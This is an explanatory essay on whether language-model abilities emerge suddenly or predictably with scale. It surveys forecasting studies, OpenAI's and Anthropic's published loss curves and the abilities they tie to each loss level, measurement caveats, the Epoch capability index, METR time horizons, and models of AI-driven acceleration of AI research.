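Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when they skipped the intermediate loss. But the setups differ. Krajewski's team held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, forecast much less far ahead, and fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. They warn that their forecasts become reliable only after a certain amount of computation, which varies by task.

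### Common factors in public models

Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used models that other people had already trained. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, while the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

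The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from its three factors. They fitted it to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and two-digit multiplication, the curves predicted the stronger models' scores well, even though the weaker models sometimes scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse, because some model families perform far better than others with the same amount of computation.

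In May 2024 Ruan's team published its formulas as predictions for models that didn't yet exist. By September the team had tested them on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up.

This is good evidence that the original jumps were parts of smooth, steep curves. But the formula uses the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, so the model must be trained first. Forecasting an untrained model's performance also requires predicting its three factors from smaller models in the same family. This is plausible because the team found that the factors rise steadily with the logarithm of computation within a family, but any error in predicting them would carry over into the forecast.

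### Fine-tuning as an early test

Snell's team tried to predict abilities that existing models lacked. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than the same kind of model given only a few examples in its prompt, so fine-tuning reveals the ability in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples reveals it in even weaker ones.

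The researchers took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model that did no better than chance, or barely better, on four benchmarks. They fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data and fitted this formula:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. When D is reduced to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, E is the predicted loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

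The researchers then used larger models to find where the ability actually appeared. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is wider than it sounds, since the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06 (on different text). When the researchers tried to forecast earlier by withholding the later saved copies, the forecast eventually failed on every task.

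Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all three sizes of Llama 2 solved less than 0.2% of the problems. Using fine-tuned versions of these models, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because doing so would require a much larger Llama 2 trained on the same data.

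The table compares how far ahead each method reached. The figures are multiples of the computation used for the largest model behind the forecast.

| Method | Reach | How well the models behind the forecast did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Extending pass rates (GPT-4) | At least 1,000 times | Each solved every included exercise at least once |
| Loss, then score | About 80 and 200 times | They improved steadily in the easier question format |
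| Common factors | About 450 times, but only with the new model's other scores | Some were only slightly above chance |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on the task | At or near chance |

Forecasts can reach a thousandfold ahead in training computation when the ability is already visible, but only about fourfold when it isn't. If a developer increases training computation tenfold between models, the shorter-range forecast comes only after the larger run has begun. The developer could still pause the run and test a saved copy, but it would be too late to use the forecast to decide whether to start.

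### Why wrong answers make scores hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though every question has a known answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that this is because the score depends on the probability a model assigns to the wrong options as well as the correct one (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*).

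A language model also gives some probability to continuations that aren't among the options. The test ignores those and checks which option has the highest probability. Here is how three models of increasing size might answer a question with two options.

| Model | Probability of the right option | Probability of the wrong option | Right option's share of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | Right |
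| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | Right |

The probability of the right option doubles from each model to the next, so the loss on it falls by 0.69 each time. A forecaster could easily extend that trend. But the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right, because the medium model has also learned to give the wrong option a high probability.

The researchers tested this on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the probability that models gave the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided that probability by the total probability of the available options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40% of the questions.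 With accuracy, the share was lower still.

The Brier score was hardly easier to predict, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. The mirage paper, which has the same lead author, had used this score to make jumps disappear. A metric can therefore give a smoother curve without being easier to predict.

Averaging over many questions doesn't fully remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the result, depending on how close either option was to winning, so the effects don't simply cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that wrong options tend to gain probability along with the right one, which forecasters can use, but for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders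 of magnitude.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, fits this explanation. It reports prediction errors below 10% on over half of the tasks it examined, but much larger errors on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The explanation doesn't cover tests where models write their own answers.

### How often forecasts work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores improved smoothly as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to follow, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

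Small choices also changed the results. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a reading test called CoQA. Which collection seemed to produce better scores at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that follow one simple kind of curve. A task with a sudden rise counts as a failure even if another method could forecast it, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all AI abilities that forecasters could predict. It does show that a forecaster can't assume a new task will scale smoothly just because others did.

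A year later, Lourie and a different team were more optimistic about predicting loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings carefully. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, but when they tried 256, they got an accurate one. Forecasts still became unreliable for models much larger than those used to fit the law.

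Like Du and colleagues, they treat models trained on the same data as equally able whenever their losses match, even if nobody can say in advance what the models will be able to do. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently. Even if the rule holds, it applies only to models trained on the same data. Developers routinely change their data between generations of models, and each change can alter the relationship between loss and ability that a forecast depends on.

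Newer methods have reduced the errors. In their paper on "neural" scaling laws, Hu and colleagues trained a network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) included post-training, which most of these studies leave out. They used thousands of open-weight models to estimate, for each level of pretraining computation, the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. They then checked whether models released in the following months stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising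 as methods improved, so models with the same pretraining computation could reach higher scores.

The best curve missed the 98% target by an average of 2.2 points, only somewhat better than the 3.6 points for a simple baseline that ignored computation and used one limit for every model. The test covered only levels of computation that earlier models had reached, so it measures how well forecasts hold up when methods change, not how well they extend to larger models.

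Researchers have also begun to make forecasts that outsiders can check. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the Marin team announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, which then achieved a lower loss. Like OpenAI's expectation for its next range of losses, this forecast was of loss, not of any ability.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses language models to make such forecasts. In one example, a model received the first 20% of a small training run and its settings, then predicted the remaining losses with an average error of 0.045. Repeating the last observed value gave an error of 1.24, but that baseline is easy to beat early in training, when the loss is almost certain to keep falling.

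*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer to predicting an ability by using an early sign inside small language models to forecast when induction heads will form during training. The researchers fixed their forecasting rule in advance, then applied it once to ten new runs of a model design they hadn't used before. All ten results fell within the predicted ranges. They also trained models that couldn't develop the ability, to measure how often the method gave false alarms. But they already knew which ability to expect and what to look for inside the network, which nobody knows for an ability that no model has shown.

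### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would have to begin before a developer trains a much larger model.

1. Outside researchers choose perhaps 20 abilities, including several at which every existing model does no better than chance, and write new questions for each.
2. They fix the metric, the prompts and the score that counts as having the ability. They also fix the number of attempts at each question, since *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that this number affects how predictable a pass rate is.
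3. The developer discloses the planned training computation and post-training. Forecasters then publish the probability that the new model will have each ability, and the range of computation over which they expect it to appear.
4. The developer trains several models on the way up to the largest, and the outside researchers test them all.
5. The researchers compare the forecasts with simple baselines. One baseline assumes that nothing will change, another extends the trend from the last two models, and a third gives every ability the same probability.

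Without baselines, a poor forecast can look good. Suppose 5 of the 20 abilities appear. A forecaster who predicted that none would appear would be right about 15 of them, or 75%, without any skill. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows differences in skill more clearly than the percentage correct. Giving every ability a probability of 25% gives a score of 0.19, while giving 80% to the five that appear and 10% to the others gives 0.02. The researchers should also compare the widths of the predicted ranges, because a wide enough range will always contain the result.

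If forecasters clearly beat the baselines on abilities that every earlier model lacked, those abilities were predictable, even if they rose steeply. If forecasters succeeded only on abilities that smaller models already showed, developers could forecast how those abilities would grow but would have little warning of new ones. If forecasters predicted the loss correctly but did no better than the baselines on any ability, Wei and colleagues would have been right that abilities can appear unexpectedly even when the loss falls smoothly.

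## What do the companies' published loss curves show?

Until late 2026, the leading companies kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether the strongest models gain new abilities at particular levels of loss. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. Under the proposed standards, as Kaplan summarises them, each developer would commit not to pass agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve.

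### The abilities at each level

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own codebase. The figures are for base models, before any post-training. Yang's summary of Pachocki's post pairs levels of loss with abilities. The table's middle columns convert each loss to an equivalent number of equally likely options (e^loss) and to the average probability the model gave the right token (e^−loss, a geometric mean).

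| Loss | Equally likely options | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Reason effectively in a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Under 2.2 | Over 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solve one long-standing open problem after another |
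| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | 50% | Something new, which nobody can yet name or test for |

The average probability of the right token rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, yet the later model solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

Mathematics is the most striking case. According to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in the company's Slack. Staff who had once done mathematics themselves found this almost surreal. Su (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, adds that nobody had trained the models for particular problems. Because OpenAI was already testing its models on open problems, a new decision to test them can't alone explain the run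 of solutions.

### One curve, two readings

These figures can be used to support either side of the dispute over suddenness. People who expect sudden abilities can point out that mathematics and cybersecurity, which have little in common, both changed at a loss somewhat below 0.8. Those who expect smooth progress can reply that the loss itself is continuous and that an open problem is an all-or-nothing test, because a proof with one gap leaves the problem open, however much better it is than the previous attempt.

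*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a large set of results from an internal model that OpenAI released in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. So even during the rush of solutions, it made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted.

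A success rate of 9% could have risen steadily to that level or jumped there suddenly. The figures below are invented, except for the rough size of the list and the final result.

| Loss | Problems solved out of 4,000, if the rate triples at each step | Problems solved out of 4,000, if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 4 |
| 0.76 | 360 | 360 |

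In the steady case, anyone who had plotted the first three results on a logarithmic scale could have predicted the fourth. People watching the Slack threads would probably still have described the change in either column as sudden.

The dates of OpenAI's announcements suggest that the ability built up over several months. OpenAI reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that an unreleased model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI announced that result in May, ten more in August and the 372 in October. This is weak evidence, because a company decides when to announce results and how many to hold back. It would be much stronger if the loss of the model behind each announcement were known. If the May model's loss was already close to 0.76, its success fits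 the threshold Pachocki names, but if it was 0.85, the ability had begun to appear well before the loss reached that level.

An OpenAI study of 10 November, as described by Huxiu, also points to gradual change. It found that as pretraining loss falls, models keep getting better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps. This ability differs from research mathematics, but the finding is relevant to the dispute because it concerns the same company's models and the ability seems to improve as loss falls, with no reported threshold.

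### Nobody predicted which ability would appear where

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's chart.

The remark is a slightly unfair test of outside forecasters, because nobody outside OpenAI could see the vertical axis until that day. It applies more strongly to OpenAI, whose researchers had tracked the loss for years. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the models existed, which is much easier than forecasting the abilities. Someone could make a similar table from almost any series of improving models by writing the most impressive new skill beside each one.

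The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is different because OpenAI named it in advance. But the company expects only that further transformative abilities will appear there, and almost any impressive result would fit that. Pachocki's account therefore fits the pattern Wei's team described in 2022, in which researchers can forecast the loss but not the abilities that come with it.

Even the size of the next step is uncertain. Pachocki notes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor, for this dataset, and that small drops near it could bring large gains in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would close 44% of the gap to the floor if the floor is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3.

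### Why did the loss fall so fast in 2026?

The abilities arrived close together partly because the loss suddenly began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses against release date, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI also plotted. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

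Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate. Abilities spread evenly along that stretch of the curve would therefore seem to arrive in a burst, even if none of them had a threshold. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would enter its next range less than five months after reaching 0.76, though the steeper line is based on only a few models.

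There are several possible explanations for the faster fall in loss, and more than one may be true. Raschka would like OpenAI to publish a chart of loss against training computation, which would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What the chart would look like |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used far more computation | The 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, but much further along |
| Better algorithms or data | The 2026 models lie below the old curve |
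| OpenAI caught up after a delay | The 2026 models are further along and below the old curve, after a long period with few larger runs |
| A flaw in the measurement | The improvement mostly disappears when OpenAI measures the loss on other text |

OpenAI's models were at about 0.90 in 2024. At the rate Hoffmann's team measured, halving the removable error takes about 90 times as much computation. Falling from 0.90 to 0.76 through computation alone would then take about 17 times as much if the floor is 0.5, and 60 times as much if it is 0.6. Both figures are rough because the rate was measured on ordinary text in 2022, but they suggest that better methods probably account for some of the improvement.

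According to Su, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-running research and investment in computation, and only a small part of it so far to AI that automates research. Huxiu reports that some researchers credit Codex with useful ideas for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't show that Codex caused the sevenfold acceleration.

### The catch-up account

gw offers a less dramatic explanation. For about two years OpenAI tried to train larger base models and failed, while its researchers kept finding improvements that it couldn't yet use at full scale. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had more chips by then than its earlier runs had needed, so it could follow Spud with several larger runs in quick succession.

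gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another very large training run, since outside estimates put the length of one at three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

OpenAI's own numbers partly support this account. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved, so progress before 2026 was not slow and steady. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so they probably share a base model or something close to it. Counting them separately makes the line flatter, because three products built on one pretraining run look like three attempts that made no progress.

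GPT-4.5 is the exception, reaching 0.876 in February 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored about the same. A straight line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 falls by about 0.05 a year and would reach roughly 0.80 by September 2026. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that month. If that model is the one at 0.76, catching up to the line would account for about 0.10 of the 0.14 fall since 2024, and the other 0.04 would be progress beyond the old trend. A line through two points is crude, but it makes a sevenfold change in the underlying pace of research look unlikely.

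The catch-up account explains why the loss fell quickly, but not why particular abilities appeared at particular losses. Even if every detail of it is right, the ability to do research mathematics could still appear only once the loss falls to 0.76, and OpenAI would have reached that loss later than it could have.

### Is the measurement sound?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

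The choice of test data could make the loss curve misleading. OpenAI measured its models on code, and developers adjust how much code they include in training. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on code would have fallen faster than the loss on other text. A model trained in 2023 also can't know about programming libraries released in 2025, so if the sample is recent, older models will do worse on it for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. And if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output may predict it unusually well.

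The improvement on code would still be real despite these effects, but it would be a poorer guide to progress in general. Measuring the same 13 models on books, web pages and code written before 2022 would be an obvious check. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models barely changed with the type of text, which is mildly reassuring, though nobody has shown the same for OpenAI's models.

Another problem is that models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) traces perplexity to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM, who used it to measure how difficult a speech recognition task was. Perplexity depends on how hard the predictions are as well as how good the model is. Predicting one character is easier than predicting a whole word, so a model that works in smaller pieces has a lower loss per piece. The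 notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore warn against comparing models that use different vocabularies.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. If it uses 5% fewer, each token carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve too flat and the later acceleration look too large. But it couldn't have produced the fall in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. OpenAI could remove the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

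OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small, but random error is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.14. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.015. Similarity between neighbouring tokens increases this error, but testing every model on the same tokens reduces the error in comparisons between them. The small sample is a bigger problem for exact thresholds, because if the figures are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02, they can't show whether an ability appeared at 0.76 or 0.78. A small set of files from one company may also not represent code in general.

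Comparing loss curves between companies is harder still, because companies use different test data as well as different tokenizers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) partly solves this by fitting formulas that translate scaling laws from one dataset to another, and demonstrates them on six pretraining datasets and eleven other tasks. Companies would still need to measure some models on the same text before they could fit such a formula to their own systems.

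### Abilities that grew while the loss stood still

A more serious objection is that loss doesn't capture every improvement in ability. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separate them. GPT-5.2 is one of two models that Simon Willison called an inflection point for programming. A threshold in pretraining loss can't explain this well-known example of a seemingly sudden ability, because GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4's. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is another example, and Yang reports that Pachocki accepts the general point that a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its loss.

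One possible reply is that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this view, GPT-4's base model already had much of the knowledge that programming required, and OpenAI needed three years to make it accessible. Research mathematics might need more knowledge than any base model with a loss of 0.90 contains.

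That may be right, but it means a threshold depends on more than the base model's loss. OpenAI's models solved their run of open problems at a loss of about 0.76 with the post-training and reasoning methods of 2026. The same base might have solved none of them with the methods of 2023, and a base at 0.82 might be enough with those of 2028. Each entry in Pachocki's table therefore applies to a base model combined with particular later training, and the loss at which a model could solve such problems would rise as that training improved.

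### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's view of loss

Kaplan plots the falling loss curves of Anthropic and OpenAI on separate charts, which makes sense because their loss levels aren't comparable. Three Claude Sonnet models have similar losses, but their scores rise from one model to the next. This shows that loss doesn't reflect all of the progress at Anthropic either, although it misses less there than at OpenAI.

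Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica describes two of Anthropic's concerns. A company that can't lower its loss any further would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also spend the wait finding better ways to train, then move ahead quickly once the limit rose. Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight results apply to the leading companies.

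These policy arguments also bear on whether particular abilities appear at particular levels of loss. If a dangerous ability appeared only when the loss fell below 0.70, a limit at 0.72 would prevent it, however much reinforcement learning a company used. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning makes sense only if such training can produce important new abilities while the loss stays the same, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

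### Figures the companies could publish next

Neither company has published the results of many models on the same tests, plotted against loss, which would be the most useful evidence here. OpenAI could start with mathematics, since it has both the models and the 4,000 problems. It could give each of its base models the same post-training, reasoning budget and number of attempts per problem, then publish how many problems each model solved. A success rate that rose by a similar factor with each drop in loss would count against a threshold, while one that stayed at zero down to a loss of 0.78 and reached 9% at 0.76 would be strong evidence for a threshold.

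The test should include copies of the models saved partway through training. The 13 models are unevenly spaced, and a gap like the one in the Gopher family can make steady improvement look sudden.

To test whether abilities cluster, the researchers would also need tests in unrelated subjects, chosen before they saw the results. They could pick 20 abilities and record the loss at which each one passes a fixed success rate. If the abilities were spread evenly between losses of 0.99 and 0.76, a range of 0.03 would contain two or three of them on average. Ten in one such range would be hard to explain by chance, provided that the models were closely spaced in loss and the abilities didn't all depend on a single skill, such as keeping a long argument consistent.

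Anthropic could then repeat the tests on its own models, after both companies had measured their losses on the same public text. If the same abilities appeared at matching losses in models built by different people from different data, the level of loss would explain when they appear. Otherwise, OpenAI's table would describe only OpenAI's models.

The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test than any of the old data, because it has not been reached yet. Before its next large training run, OpenAI could take part in the kind of forecasting test proposed earlier. The forecasts would be of the loss at which each ability will appear, instead of the amount of computation.

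## Has progress jumped over time, and could AI research done by AI make it jump?

OpenAI's loss figures cover base models from a single company. Researchers mostly use two public measures to see whether finished AI systems have improved suddenly, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both show progress getting faster since 2024, and people who expect AI to take over AI research soon rely heavily on these measures.

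### How the two measures work

Benchmarks wear out. A test that was hard in 2022 can't separate the best models of 2026, which all get nearly full marks, and a test that does separate them would give most 2022 models a zero. Epoch AI gets round this by fitting one formula to many benchmarks at once:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores, which allows comparison of two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

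On a benchmark with D = 140 and s = 0.2, a model with an ECI of 130 scores 12%, one at 140 scores 50% and one at 150 scores 88%. Each ten-point step multiplies the odds of success by 7.4. On any given test, equal steps on the ECI are meant to multiply the odds by the same factor.

The time horizon uses human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model's 50% horizon is four hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, it has an 80% chance on a one-hour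 task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every four-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them, and the human times come from people who are new to the project.

Each doubling of task length counts as an equal step on this measure, but doublings don't all add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

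### Jump, bend or noise?

In these records, progress jumped if one model lands above the old trend by more than the measurement error and later models continue at the old pace. If the pace changes for several releases, the trend bent. A change smaller than the measurement error may be noise.

By this rule, the ECI trend bent in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose 90% faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. These are some of the models that led or nearly led the index.

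| Model | Release | ECI | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 115 to 133 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127 | 117 to 130 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135 | 130 to 140 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 140 to 144 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 144 to 149 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 152 to 158 |

Epoch AI notes that the change in pace roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so a new method probably explains it better than models reaching a threshold of scale. No single release accounts for the change. The earlier pace is uncertain because the error ranges for early models are wide.

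Claude Fable 5's 36-point lead over GPT-4 in June 2026 compares with 28 points for Gemini 3 Pro seven months earlier. That is a rate of about 14 points a year, which is no faster than in 2024 and 2025, though two models make a crude trend. By November the leaders were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Growth in the time horizon has also sped up, but more gradually. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* calculated shorter doubling times for recent years. The last row comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a report on METR's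 November 2026 update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as measured in 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The trend in this task length, called the time horizon, is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

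The best-known apparent jump in this record may be noise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the 2025 pace, it would have been about 7. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes 7. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long.

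Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a real jump. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to it because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical gain in discovering them was unclear.

Mythos Preview's general ability is harder to classify. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, it scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken six months. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup depended on where it started the new trend. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the trend started at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it started one model later.

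More data settled this in favour of a sustained increase in pace rather than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With Anthropic's internal models included, the faster pace continues after Mythos.

### When AI does the research

A bend could become something more dramatic if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This wouldn't require a threshold anywhere. Let A be the quality of a company's AI methods, meaning how much ability they get out of each chip. A simple growth equation is

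growth rate of A = c × A^p / A^q

The constant c stands for the company's chips and staff. The exponent p measures how strongly better AI raises research output, and q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, research output rises by a factor of 2^p, but the next doubling takes 2^q times as much research.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and p is 1. The table compares a world in which ideas get harder slowly with one in which they get harder quickly.

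| Doubling | Months it takes if q = 0.5 | Months it takes if q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 2.1 | 68 |
| All six | 36 | 203 |

In the first world, progress accelerates until the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. In practice, something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would slow progress before then. In the second world, progress slows even though AI helps just as much with the research. During the first year, nobody could tell from the pace alone which world they were in.

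Real companies also keep adding chips and people, so c grows. When q is larger than p, steady growth in c keeps progress from fading, and its pace eventually settles at q/(q − p) times what it would have been without AI's help. If p is half of q, AI permanently doubles the pace of progress but never causes an explosion. A doubling could therefore be a temporary boost, a lasting faster pace, or the start of an explosion.

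### The evidence for acceleration

METR tried to measure this feedback at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, up to late October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

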